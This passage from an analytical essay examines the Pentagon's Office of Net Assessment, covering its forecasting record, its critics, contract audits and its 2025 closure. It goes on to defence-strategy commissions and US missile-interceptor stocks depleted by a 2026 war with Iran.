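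Other claims are too vague to test. Krepinevich gave no date by which carriers or tanks would stop being central, and in 2010 CSBA still listed carriers' vulnerability as a possible change by 2050. The revolution has also proved hard to date. At a workshop in March 2010, participants argued about whether American forces had moved much beyond the equivalent of the late 1920s. *Signs of a Revolution*, a 1995 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, set a span of twenty to fifty years for the office's hypothesis, so nobody could declare it wrong before 2045.

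The political scientist Stephen Biddle objects to the concept itself. According to CSBA, he argues that none of the usual definitions picks out a single period of revolutionary change in warfare since 1918. CSBA replies that he can say this only by leaving out nuclear weapons. The reply is fair, but it does not answer his objection for conventional war, where even supporters of the concept disagree about what counts as a revolution. *Analyses of Speed and Adoption of RMA in Post-Cold War Environment* (2010) lists eleven candidates since 1945, from missile defence to "dominant battlespace superiority", and acknowledges that analysts have not necessarily agreed on the list. With so many candidates, some revolution will usually seem to be under way.

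### China

The office was interested in Asia from the start. Skypek notes that the topics suggested for national net assessments in 1973 included the nuclear balance there. Krepinevich makes the strongest claim about China in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He says that four years before the Soviet collapse (about 1987), the office concluded that Moscow was in fundamental decline and that the United States should start thinking about Beijing.

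His own 1992 assessment is less emphatic. It ranks Germany and Japan among the countries that could compete at once. It puts China in a second group, with India, Israel and perhaps Brazil, that might begin to compete significantly in about ten years. Elsewhere he wrote that China, like France and Russia, might become a full competitor within twenty years. A defense secretary reading this would have learned that China was worth watching, but not that it would be America's main rival.

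The office focused more on China over the next two decades. The United States had promised to defend countries such as Japan, but Krepinevich says that planning exercises sponsored by the office revealed that the American military had no concept for defending its allies against Chinese aggression. Unlike a forecast about Chinese missiles, this finding did not depend on China becoming stronger.

By the end of the 1990s, many others were worried about China. A RAND study for the Air Force described it as a rising power that might soon be able to challenge the American position in East Asia. The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century (1999) considered a future in which political, military and business elites held China together by appealing to nationalism. The Department of Defense (2000) told Congress that Beijing might emerge as the leading power in Asia. If the 1987 date is right,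 the office was about a decade ahead of them. But the evidence for that date is a former staff member's account of work that is still mostly secret.

The Congressional Research Service's *China's Emergence as a Major Economic Power* (2000) made one of the easiest of these forecasts to check. It projected that China would have an economy of $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion and a population of 1.5 billion by 2025. China's output passed the top of that range in the early 2010s, and its population levelled off at about 1.4 billion. The economic forecast was badly wrong, but readers can measure the error because it gave figures, which they could not do if it had predicted only that China would become more powerful.

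China's military made real but uneven progress. By 2010 China was testing a ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers, and its missiles could already reach the American air base at Kadena on Okinawa. But in 2013 Watts still thought China faced formidable barriers to approaching the capabilities of American forces.

In 2016 the office studied what would happen if a war with China or Russia dragged on. It found that the United States needed much larger stocks of munitions, was short of skilled workers and rare-earth metals, and could not quickly increase production of important weapons. Krepinevich argues that the country would have been far better prepared for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine if officials had listened.

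### Keeping score

| Date | Forecast | What happened | Were others saying it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Precision weapons and sensors will transform warfare, perhaps within 20 years | Guided weapons dominated American air campaigns by 2003 | Yes, Soviet officers since the 1970s | Largely right, but not original |
| 1992 | America cannot keep its monopoly for ever | It still had a near-monopoly in 2013 | Yes, and many expected it to end sooner | Plausible, but undated |
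| 1992 | The worst threat may be a well-armed "Streetfighter State" | Long wars against lightly armed insurgents | North Vietnam and Iran had set the pattern | Half right |
| 1992 | Tanks, manned aircraft and large warships will matter less | Carriers were still central in 2010 | Yes, it was an old argument | Too vague |
| 1992 | China may be a full competitor within 20 years | A serious regional threat by 2013, without America's global reach | Many more by 2000 | Half right |
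| 1994 | Major competitors may emerge in 20 to 30 years | China did | Many more by 2000 | Right, but the published extracts name no country |
| 2016 | A long war would expose shortages of munitions and factory capacity | America was poorly prepared for the war in Ukraine, according to Krepinevich | The defense secretary found the topic odd | Probably right |

This record is respectable but not a fair sample, because the people who have written most about the forecasts tend to be insiders. Krepinevich was assessing his own work, Watts had served two tours in the office, and Marshall wrote in 2002 that the 1992 assessment had "held up well over time". Watts does report the misses, but an insider choosing examples for an article defending the office will tend to remember the successes.

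The office also sponsored a great many studies. The Department of Defense's *Litigation Release* page lists about fifty reports, many of them the office's. Their subjects include West African jihadists, a rearmed Japan, Chinese family size, the Kurds, stress among national leaders and "The Next 100 Years". One report, from October 2012, is about mobilising for a protracted conventional war and predates the study that Krepinevich praises by four years. After almost any crisis, someone could search this list and find a title that looked farsighted.

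Suppose that each of fifty studies has one chance in ten of resembling a later event by luck. On average five of them will look prescient, and the chance that none will is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about one in 200. An office with no foresight would therefore be expected to produce a few impressive examples. Nobody outside the Pentagon can test for real skill, because that would require scoring every study, including the secret ones, and comparing the results with what other forecasters were writing at the time.

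Defenders of the office can answer that prediction was never the purpose. Krepinevich wrote in 1992 that he wanted to provoke further thought. Marshall said the assessment was meant to clarify the choices facing senior officials, such as how to encourage new ideas and how to buy small numbers of new weapons for experiments. Such questions can be worth asking even if the war in the scenario never happens. This is a good defence, but people who use it can't also cite the successful forecasts as proof that the method works.

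They would need to show instead that the office asked important questions that others were neglecting, early enough for officials to act. The 2016 study does well by this standard. Ashton Carter, the defense secretary, was surprised that the office wanted to spend money on the subject, but he let the office go ahead. Officials could also immediately check the shortages the study described by asking manufacturers how many missiles they could make in a month.

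## The office's influence, its critics and its closure

The office commanded no forces and controlled nobody else's budget, so it could change policy only by persuading a few senior officials. Carter could have refused to pay for the 2016 study, or read it and done nothing. Outsiders find it hard to tell how often the office succeeded. According to Desch's article in The National Interest, it had produced roughly 25 net assessments by 2014, and the government had declassified only the one from 1992. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) quotes Eliot Cohen, who wrote that some of the office's products went to only one or two people.

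### Witnesses for the office

The most admiring account is *The Last Warrior*, a 2015 biography of Marshall by Krepinevich and Watts. They credit him with forcing a debate about Soviet defence spending, recognising the revolution in military affairs before anyone else in the Pentagon, and predicting that China would become America's main rival. They compare him to Henry Kissinger and Herman Kahn, and say he had more foresight than most people in the government.

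Both authors, like many others who vouch for Marshall in print, are former staff who call themselves alumni of "St. Andrew's Prep". Desch compares their book to a life of a saint. Historians can't ignore the accounts of former staff, because hardly anyone else saw the secret work. But former staff owe part of their reputations to the office, and several went on to run organisations that it paid for research.

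Their evidence is strongest for Donald Rumsfeld's second term as defense secretary, which began in 2001. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that he relied heavily on Marshall to develop ways of fighting that combined speed, precision weapons and better surveillance. Early on, Rumsfeld invited Marshall to lunch in the Pentagon dining room, where other officials would notice. Desch argues that Rumsfeld's enthusiasm for high-tech war, which Marshall had encouraged, is hard to separate from the bungled occupation of Iraq. Krepinevich and Watts write that Marshall had doubts about the plans for the Iraq war, which would mean he had little influence over the most important decision of the period.

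Desch also searched the memoirs of the defense secretaries Marshall had served and found mentions of him in only two. Rumsfeld praised him warmly, while Harold Brown, who ran the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981, mentioned him perfunctorily. Memoirs often leave out staff offices and secret papers, so the omissions are weak evidence that the other secretaries ignored him. Brown's brevity is more surprising because he was in office at the height of the competition Marshall was studying.

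The Pentagon's inspector general interviewed witnesses with less at stake, five senior officials who regularly received the office's work (DoD OIG 2022). They were generally happy with it and saw the office as an honest broker outside the Pentagon bureaucracy. One was about to start a study of Chinese strategic plans when he learned that the office had already covered what he needed. This saved his organisation some money, but that is a much smaller effect than reshaping American strategy. The officials were also likely to be favourable, because the office's director decided who received its work.

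### Desch's case against Marshall

Desch thinks Marshall habitually overstated the strength of America's opponents. In the late 1950s Marshall had access to intelligence showing that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was fairly small, yet he advised the Gaither Committee, an official panel that spread alarm about Soviet strength. He then worked part-time on John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign, which made an issue of a "missile gap" that did not exist. In the 1970s he contributed to Team B, an exercise in which hard-line outsiders re-examined the CIA's evidence and reached much gloomier conclusions than the agency had.

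The Nation's *The Man From ONA*, an article from the late 1990s, adds later examples. In 1991 the office reported that North Korea could wipe out Seoul within ten days and that American forces could do little to prevent it. A RAND study for the office put Chinese military spending at about $140 billion a year, more than twice the other high estimates and seven to eight times the commonly accepted low ones.

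Krepinevich and Watts reply that Marshall often argued the other way. He recognised early that the Warsaw Pact's conventional forces had serious weaknesses, and he expected the easy victory over Iraq in 1991. Desch himself mentions that Marshall sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés, which revealed ethnic divisions and demographic problems in the Red Army. Marshall's higher estimate of the Soviet defence burden also implied a weaker economy. His search for such weaknesses suggests that frightening people was not his only aim.

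*The Nation* called the office's conclusions about China "highly dubious" because most Chinese soldiers had weapons that were a quarter of a century old and the air force had no long-range bombers. China's later build-up has borne out the office's view of the trend. It does not confirm the office's $140 billion estimate, because that was an estimate of China's spending at the time.

Desch asks why Marshall thought the United States had to race against the Soviet Union if he knew it was so weak. Marshall would presumably have answered that the Soviet Union's weak economy made it a good target for cost-imposing policies. That answer resolves the contradiction, but it prescribes a policy rather than offering a diagnosis, which is Desch's next complaint.

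According to Desch, Marshall claimed only to diagnose but always favoured a long rivalry with the Soviet Union and nuclear forces that could fight and win a war. Krepinevich and Watts describe a man who avoided giving advice. He once told Rumsfeld to think of the Soviet competition as a game of chess, but never told him what to do. Desch suspects that the approach survived because it was so vague.

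Both descriptions could be accurate. Analysts can promote a policy through their choice of questions, even if every answer is fair. An office that studies only how to win an arms race, for example, will never report that the race is unnecessary. Much of Desch's evidence on nuclear weapons comes from Marshall's years at RAND, so it is stronger evidence about him than about the office. But the office itself later championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept for a war with China in which American stealth bombers and submarines would destroy China's long-range surveillance radar before a larger naval assault.

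Desch also examines where the office's money went. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, where Krepinevich and Watts both worked, reportedly received almost $3 million a year from Marshall's office. That was 40 per cent of the center's budget, which gave it a strong reason to speak well of the office. During the Cold War, a large share of the office's money had gone to the BDM Corporation, where Phillip Karber compared the two alliances' weapons.

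The best defence is that an office of a dozen people needs outside researchers, and its directive tells the director to cultivate a network of experts. The office also rejected 95 of the 127 research proposals, received since 2014, that the inspector general's staff examined. At least two analysts graded each proposal, but the grade for past performance put newcomers at a disadvantage. The director could also overrule the graders, although the office's written rules did not allow for this. In 2020 both analysts rated a proposal on American military strategy "marginal", which should have ruled it out, but the office awarded it $360,603. When the inspector general's staff asked why, the director and his chief of staff did not know.

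Finally, Desch argues that admirers credited Marshall with other people's ideas about precision warfare and China. He is largely right, but part of the office's job was to bring ideas like the Soviet one to the Pentagon's attention. Desch adds that Marshall was so preoccupied with both subjects that he ignored terrorism before September 2001, although the 1992 assessment included a "Streetfighter State" that would use terrorism.

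Desch wanted a systematic review of the office's secret work and thought the office should perhaps close if the work had no merit. The inspector general's later inquiries were much narrower and dealt mostly with how the office was run.

### Contracts, secrecy and output

Those inquiries began with Stefan Halper, a professor who had written four studies for the office. He had also been an FBI informant on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which made his Pentagon contracts a political issue. The Washington Times (2019) put their value at $1 million. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked the inspector general to investigate.

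For its review, DoD OIG interviewed officials and examined Halper's proposals, invoices and contract files. The files and his travel records were incomplete, and the Office of Net Assessment could not show that he had visited the places, set up the advisory group or met the people listed in his contract. James Baker, the retired Air Force officer who succeeded Marshall in 2015, told Grassley that the work was "high quality". In a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2020), Grassley asked what planet the office was living on. Readers cannot check even a good study if nobody can show how the author did the research.

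Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, had complained about the same kinds of contracting problems. According to Fox News (2025), he also complained to the director about the office's output. The office later accused him of mishandling sensitive information, and the Pentagon suspended him without pay. His lawyer said the department had destroyed him for speaking up. Whether or not the accusation was true, the dispute was awkward for the office because its founder, according to CNAS, used to say, "We're here to inform, not to please."

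DoD OIG's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment’s Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) found problems beyond Halper's contracts. The office had 92 research and support contracts worth $35.4 million between late 2015 and the end of 2020, and the auditors reviewed 23 of them, worth $13.5 million. They found that officials had improperly approved $9.8 million in invoices and that the office's staff had supervised 20 contracts without written authority. Much of the fault lay with the Pentagon's central contracting office, which awarded the contracts and was supposed to appoint the supervisors. The auditors concluded that the Office of Net Assessment might not have received everything it paid for, but they did not show that anyone had stolen money.

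Grassley's (2020) most serious charge, made in a letter to the inspector general, was that the office had not performed a net assessment since 2007, despite an average budget of about $17 million a year. That comes to about $220 million over the thirteen years to 2019. He also complained that in April 2020 the Pentagon had removed the word "shall" from the directive that required the office to produce net assessments, which he took as an attempt to cover up the office's failure.

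The inspector general's evaluation contradicts him. The inspector general's staff reviewed 29 of the office's products from 2016 to 2020, four of which were labelled net assessments. The office reported issuing two net assessments in 2020. The revised directive still lists developing net assessments first among the director's responsibilities, whether or not it uses the word "shall".

Some of the disagreement is over the word "annual". According to Grassley, Baker had testified that the office had produced no annual net assessments since 2007. The evaluators agreed that it did not produce one every year, because an assessment could take six to eight years. At that pace, the office would need six to eight in progress at once to finish one a year. It had 14 full-time staff, so each assessment would get about two people, even if everyone in the office was an analyst. In 2020 Grassley proposed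 requiring a plan for annual assessments while cutting the budget to $10 million, less than half of what the office had that year. This would probably have made the assessments much thinner.

The office's secrecy made it harder to defend. The evaluation was secret, and the inspector general released a censored version only in September 2024, two and a half years after finishing it. When Grassley asked in 2020 for a list of contracts and their titles, the office classified the whole list and later refused to reverse that decision. The evaluators saw a similar list that was marked secret even though every title on it was unclassified. Even friendly Pentagon officials could not search for studies that might help them.

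Some of the studies that became public were embarrassing. Grassley (2025) picked out a 2009 workshop report on Americans as "a warlike people", which attributed their belligerence largely to Scotch-Irish culture, and a paper on Vladimir Putin's movements and possible Asperger's syndrome. One of the office's own analysts read a proposal called "Civilization and Barbarism in Future World Politics" five times without discovering its purpose. He wrote that he would hide the resulting report, for which the office paid $648,728, from most of the department.

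An office that looks for unusual ideas will pay for some bad ones, and one senior official told the evaluators that he valued the office because it could take intellectual chances. Such an office needs a reliable way to tell good studies from bad, but the evaluators found no written procedures for choosing topics, checking sources or validating conclusions. New analysts got a reading file of several hundred pages, examples of earlier work and advice from the director. Baker refused to write more down because he did not believe that elaborate regulations produced good intellectual work, and his chief of staff called net assessment "more art" than science. The evaluators warned that unwritten procedures might be lost if the leadership changed.

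### The closure of 2025

On 7 February 2025 Grassley wrote to Hegseth, the new defense secretary, that the office had "lost its way". He asked for every net assessment since 2007 and a list of contracts. On 13 March Hegseth ordered the office closed. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reports that, under his memo, the civilian staff would move to other jobs in the department, the military staff would return to their services, and contracting officials would cancel the office's research contracts. The memo gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities.

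The department said it was closing the office to concentrate on the most pressing threats and to be more accountable and efficient. The Independent reported a claimed saving of more than $20 million a year, roughly the office's whole budget, which had been $21.25 million in 2020. The real saving would have been smaller, because the department was keeping the staff and planning a replacement.

The closure also had a political motive. On 14 March a Pentagon account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", a phrase Trump's supporters use for the investigation into his 2016 campaign. Yang, in a commentary for RSIS (2025), concludes that politics was at least part of the reason. The two explanations are compatible, because Halper's contracts were both a failure of management and a political grievance. But Hegseth could have dealt with either without sending the analysts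 away, by replacing the director and tightening control of the contracts.

The plan to rebuild the office raised a different concern. *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) quotes a Pentagon spokesman's promise that the new office would be "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". A secretary is entitled to choose which questions to ask first, but an office that has to agree with the department's priorities cannot find out whether they are the right ones, which is one purpose of a net assessment.

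Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, said the office had helped leaders through the Cold War and the department was closing it at a time that looked a lot like the Cold War. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, called the decision shortsighted. Krepinevich wrote that it would end the office's role as an independent source of strategic thinking. These are reasonable objections, but Mahnken ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, which had been one of the office's largest contractors, and Krepinevich had run it before him. Grassley welcomed the closure of an office he called "wasteful and ineffective", and other critics complained that it had neglected the wars America was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

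On 24 October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. The office had been closed for seven months, despite a 2014 law requiring an independent office. Hegseth could not fully restore it by reversing his order, because he had moved the people who could train new analysts to other jobs. The inspector general had warned of this danger in 2022, when Baker declined to write the procedures down.

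### Versions in Britain and Australia

By then two American allies had taken up the idea. In December 2020 Britain's defence secretary announced a "net assessment and challenge function" in the Ministry of Defence, which became the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge. According to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence department publication, the office arranges for independent people to test strategies before the ministry carries them out.

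The addition of "challenge" is important because the British office's remit includes questioning Britain's own strategies. This is closer to asking whether the country can do what it has said it will do than comparing it with rivals is. However, the British copied the American office's dependence on one patron, whose post is part of the British office's name.

Australia's *Defence Strategic Review* recommended net assessment in 2023. The Forge article proposes a branch of at most ten permanent staff, on long loan from elsewhere in the defence organisation, with outside specialists brought in when needed. The branch would report to both the department's top civil servant and the chief of the armed forces, and sit outside the normal chain of command, as the military's inspector-general does.

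Having two masters would give the branch some protection if one of them disliked its findings. The staff loans could undermine that protection, because an analyst from the division that designs Australia's forces might have to report that the design was wrong and then go back to work there. The article also proposes delivering a net assessment every three or six months. The American office took years over each one, so the Australian branch would have to write something much shorter or keep updating the same assessment.

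The Forge article answers several objections, including that Australia could rely on American or British assessments. It replies that those countries have different interests and that an opponent might react differently to Australia than to the United States. It concedes that the work needs many specialists and that building the expertise would take several years. It gives no examples of decisions that the British office improved, so its case for the method rests on what Australia might gain and on the reputation of the original American office.

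### The trouble with having one patron

Marshall reported directly to the secretary of defense. This protected the office from most of the Pentagon but not from the secretary, and its standing varied a good deal.

| Secretary | In office | What happened to the office |
|---|---|---|
| James Schlesinger | 1973–75 | Brought Marshall into the Pentagon as its first director |
| Caspar Weinberger | 1981–87 | In 1985 it reported to the undersecretary for policy |
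| William Cohen | 1997–2001 | Proposed downgrading it in 1997, then gave way |
| Donald Rumsfeld | 2001–06 (second term) | Relied heavily on Marshall |
| Chuck Hagel | 2013–15 | Put it under the undersecretary for policy; Congress then required a direct line to the secretary |
| Ashton Carter | 2015–17 | Chose a new director, partly to get more work on near-term threats |
| Pete Hegseth | From 2025 | Closed it, then restored it with less money and lower standing |

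Marshall's friends saved the office in 1997. *The Nation* reports that hawkish members of Congress and defence executives organised a campaign led by James Roche, a former aide to Marshall who was by then an executive at the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Sympathetic articles appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* and elsewhere, and Cohen backed down. But this kind of support hurts an assessor's credibility, because when arms manufacturers defend an office, people will reasonably wonder whether its findings help to sell arms. By 2025 Marshall was dead, and his allies could not stop Hegseth from closing the office.

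The problem would be worse for an office that checked whether the department could keep the defense secretary's promises. A secretary may welcome a report that China is stronger than people thought, because it supports a request for more money. The secretary is much less likely to welcome a report that the department cannot keep those promises, and can close the office that wrote it.

Several safeguards might help, though none is complete. A law can require the office to exist, but Hegseth closed it anyway. Written methods and a catalogue of past work would make it easier to start again after a closure. Publishing more assessments would let outsiders judge the office for themselves. In 2025 its defenders had to rely mostly on the 1992 assessment and their own memories. But officials may be less candid about American weaknesses if Beijing can read what they say.

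The Australian strategists Paul Dibb and Richard Brabin-Smith wanted net assessment to be an "obligatory part" of the way officials advise on defence policy. Ministers could still reject an assessment, but they would find it harder to avoid receiving one. Assessors are better protected if they work for someone outside the department being assessed. The US Government Accountability Office reports to Congress, so a defense secretary can ignore its findings but cannot reassign its staff.

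## Official audits of defence promises against means

Congress can check for itself whether the Pentagon can keep its promises. It can appoint a commission to judge a whole defence strategy, ask its budget analysts what a war has used up, or have GAO's auditors find out whether an office can still do its job. Unlike the Office of Net Assessment, these bodies start from a commitment and check whether the means exist to meet it. They also publish much of what they find.

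### How many wars at once?

In its 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon committed to being able to defeat one major power while deterring other enemies from taking advantage. Congress had already created a commission to review the strategy. The leaders of both parties on the House and Senate armed services committees chose its twelve members. The law gave the commission $5 million and required the defense secretary to supply it with analysis and briefings. Its members read classified documents and heard from the secretary, the service chiefs and James Baker, then the director of the Office of Net Assessment.

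In *Providing for the Common Defense*, the National Defense Strategy Commission concluded that the United States faced five serious adversaries (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups) in at least three regions, but that the Pentagon had largely given up planning for two wars at once and was sizing its forces for one. The commissioners thought a large war with China or Russia might leave too little to deter anyone else. They wrote that the country was very near "strategic insolvency".

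Part of their evidence came from asking different officials similar questions. Defence leaders spoke of "accepting risk" in the Middle East but did not agree on what that meant in practice. They all wanted to deter adversaries but did not agree on what deterrence would take or cost. If the people responsible for a plan describe it differently, they probably don't have one yet, and auditors can easily check this without counting tanks.

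The commissioners recommended raising the defence budget by 3 to 5 per cent a year above inflation, which would add between 16 and 28 per cent over five years, but they did not work out what the strategy would cost. The range came from testimony that Defense Secretary James Mattis and General Joseph Dunford had given in 2017 about what they needed to carry out the previous administration's strategy. The commissioners had therefore applied an estimate for the old strategy to the new one, although they admitted that the number was "more illustrative than definitive". They also mentioned that the Pentagon could instead expect less of its strategy.

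Andrew Krepinevich, one of the twelve commissioners, added a dissent on two points. The commission had listed seven "operational challenges" for the armed forces, and he found the list almost identical to one the Pentagon drew up in 2001, when the United States had no major rival. He objected that one item, developing a shared network for communications and intelligence, was a capability, whereas a challenge is a problem that an enemy poses. His own list named the enemies and the places. One item was defending American interests along the island chain off China's coast against a "technically advanced, numerically superior enemy".

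He also complained that his colleagues had asked for more submarines, air defences and long-range weapons without showing why these deserved priority, even though they had just criticised the Pentagon for weak analysis. He called this "profoundly unhelpful". He was largely right, and his objection rests on Marshall's old point that military power exists only in relation to a particular opponent. But secrecy was partly to blame, because the Pentagon had classified the challenges in its own strategy and the commissioners could publish only a general substitute. Krepinevich didn't put numbers on his list either, because he lacked the resources for the analysis needed to rank the challenges.

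A second commission reviewed the 2022 strategy with research support from RAND. Four of its eight members had served on the first. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024) found unanimously that the situation had deteriorated and that the government had not adopted many of the earlier recommendations. The Pentagon was still planning for one major war. The commissioners wanted forces that could protect the United States and, at the same time, deter or fight China, lead NATO against Russia and help to contain Iran.

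The commissioners quoted a defence strategist's warning that "a force that can only wage one conflict is effectively a zero-conflict force". A president with enough forces for only one war may not dare to fight it, because none would be left for the next. The argument is good, but it does not show how large the force should be, and the commissioners wrote that they were "not resourced" to analyse the whole force structure. They could be specific where a service had set its own target. The Navy, for example, had fewer than 300 crewed ships, while its recent assessments called for 321 to 404.

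Hoffman (2025), in *The Next National Defense Strategy*, criticises proposals to return to a two-war standard when the United States has a debt of $36 trillion and may soon pay more than $1 trillion a year in interest. He would adjust the commitments by having the Pentagon rank its missions and size its forces accordingly, while both commissions mainly wanted to increase the means. Some commissioners had an interest in higher spending. Gary Roughead, a co-chair in 2018, sat on the board of Northrop Grumman, and Jack Keane, who served on both commissions, was executive chairman of the vehicle maker AM General. These ties do not make the finding wrong, but they are a reason to want the missing calculation.

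### What the Iran war used up

The commissions warned about wars that had not happened, but after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, analysts could begin to measure how one war affects the stocks needed for another. A few days later Boyle (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to work out the cost.

On 15 September, CBO put the cost of the Iran war up to 1 August at about $38 billion, including $21.7 billion to replace munitions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*. CBO estimated that the United States had used between one-half and two-thirds of its combined stock of four types of missile interceptor since June 2025, so the headline gives the top of the range. That period includes an earlier war, in which American forces fired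 many interceptors to defend Israel. Rebuilding the stock would take at least five years, even with faster production.

The Pentagon does not disclose how many interceptors it has, so the Congressional Budget Office compared the number reportedly fired with the number the Pentagon had ever bought. This could understate the share of the stockpile used, because the Pentagon may have already used some of those missiles in tests. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a similar estimate in April from public budget documents, but subtracted 5 per cent for testing and training.

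The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) cites a press report that American forces had fired about 1,700 Patriot, 200 THAAD and 150 Standard interceptors. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that they fired more than 150 THAADs and about 80 Standards in the June 2025 war. The total is roughly 2,300. If that is between half and two-thirds of the stock, the United States started with roughly 3,450 to 4,600 interceptors and has 1,150 to 2,300 left.

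The Pentagon's inspector general, citing the department's own acquisition office, reported "strategic inventory shortfalls", while President Donald Trump said in September that the United States had more munitions than it could ever think of using. He may be close to the truth about bombs. According to CSIS, the country has plenty of guided bombs that cost under $100,000 and carry the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million cruise missile. But the aircraft has to fly much closer to the target to drop them, and no cheap weapon can replace an interceptor against a ballistic missile.

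The simplest estimate of how long a shortfall will last is:

replacement time = missiles used ÷ missiles delivered to one's own forces each year

Park reports in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that about 650 Patriot missiles are made each year, half of which go to other countries. At that rate, the United States would need more than five years to replace 1,700 missiles, or about two years and seven months if it kept every one. The manufacturer plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030, which would cut the time to under two years even if half still went abroad.

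The table combines Park's production figures and dates with the reported use. It also includes the Tomahawk and JASSM, both land-attack cruise missiles, because they would also be needed in a war with China. The stock figures for these two missiles are estimates from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*.

| Missile | Stock before the war | Used against Iran | Made each year | Planned yearly capacity | Back to pre-war stock |
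|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Secret | About 1,700 | 650, half for other countries | 2,000 | After May 2029 |
| THAAD | Secret | About 200 | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | 3,100 | Over 1,000 | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | 4,400 | About 1,100 | Nearly 500 ordered | Already near its maximum | Within about a year |

JASSM stocks will recover quickly because the Air Force had been buying the missile steadily for years, while the Navy had ordered an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year. Park's dates for the interceptors may be too early because he used the lower estimates of use available in the spring. The Payne Institute's *Iran War Supplemental* (2026) estimates that THAAD interceptor stocks fell by about 40 per cent and will take three to eight years to rebuild. CBO's five-year figure also covers the missiles fired in 2025.

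More money will not help much before 2029. Park concludes that the problem is time rather than money. After Congress funds a batch of JASSM cruise missiles, the Pentagon takes about six months to sign a contract. The first missile arrives 36 months after that, and the last one 11 months later.

Funding was also uncertain. The administration asked Congress for $21 billion for munitions, but CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* estimates that only $7.6 billion of the request was for missiles used in the war. Covering the rest of CBO's $21.7 billion would take about $14 billion from other budgets.

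### One stock, several promises

The United States may truthfully tell each of two allies that it has enough Patriot missiles to defend that ally. But both answers refer to the same missiles, so there may not be enough to defend both allies at once.

Suppose Blue has 1,000 interceptors and makes 100 a year. It has promised to defend one ally in the east, which would take 700, and another in the south, which would take 600. Blue can keep either promise alone with interceptors to spare.

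| What happens | Available for the east | Needed in the east | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the east only | 1,000 | 700 | None; 300 to spare |
| Both wars at once, south supplied first | 400 | 700 | 300 |
| War in the south, then in the east two years later | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| War in the south, then in the east four years later | 800 | 700 | None; 100 to spare |
| The same, but Blue sells half its output to allies | 600 | 700 | 100 |

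An auditor who checked each promise separately would pass both. The third row also shows that two wars compete for the same missiles if the second begins before Blue has replaced what it used in the first, even if they don't overlap. The commissions debated how many wars the United States should be able to fight at once, but with a replacement time of five years, wars several years apart are effectively simultaneous.

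The real claims on American interceptors are more complicated than Blue's. By Park's count, seventeen other countries use the Patriot, and they have ordered nearly 1,900 of the latest version since 2020. Ukraine needs it against Russian missiles. Saudi Arabia ordered 360 THAADs in 2017 and had received only some of them by 2026. It has since used up much of its stock against Iran. Switzerland threatened to buy a different system after being told that its Patriots might be late. Japan may have to wait for 400 Tomahawks, which would weaken an ally that the United States is counting on against China.

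In its 2026 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon promised to "erect a strong denial defense along the First Island Chain", which runs from Japan to the Philippines. In *Theater Missile Defense Inventory*, a study for the Heritage Foundation, Fein (2026) judges current interceptor stocks insufficient for a long war with China and thinks Chinese missiles could put the main American air base on Guam out of action within days. CSIS also considered the stocks too small for such a war, even before the fighting in Iran.

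Sharing a stock is not foolish in itself. A town doesn't buy a fire engine for every house. It relies on fires being rare and mostly unrelated, and the second assumption may fail in war. Suppose that each of Blue's two opponents has a 20 per cent chance of attacking within the replacement period. If they decide independently, Blue will face both 4 per cent of the time. But if a war in the south raises the chance of an attack in the east to 60 per cent, the figure is 12 per cent:

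chance of both wars = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The 60 per cent figure depends on how the eastern opponent judges Blue's position, so estimating it takes a net assessor rather than a budget document. The figure could also fall. CSIS suggests that American skill in Iran may impress China, which last fought a war in 1979 and fought badly, enough for it to hold back until the stocks recover.

Two weeks after CBO's analysis, Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, reported that the Pentagon's update to Congress listed accomplishments but masked depleted arsenals, strategic distractions and a quiet retreat from European defence. Leaving out the interceptor shortage mainly kept Congress from learning how the Pentagon planned to manage it. The department has reasons to conceal a shortage that an enemy could exploit, but CBO had just published an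 estimate of this one.

### A testing office with a quarter of its staff

Planners need to know how well interceptors work as well as how many there are. A stock of 1,000 interceptors, each fired at a different missile, will stop about 800 missiles if each has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, but only about 500 if the chance is 50 per cent. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, exists to make sure that the Pentagon learns how well its weapons work before it uses them in war.

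On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff and drop any work the law did not require. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, puts the cuts at about 74 per cent of staff and nearly 80 per cent of the budget. A Senate committee then called for a review. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) covers what had changed in the office and whether it could still oversee the largest weapons programmes as the law requires, as well as the others on its list.

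The list had 173 programmes in 2025. If it stayed the same length while the staff fell by 74 per cent, each remaining person would have nearly four times as many:

increase in workload = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 3.8

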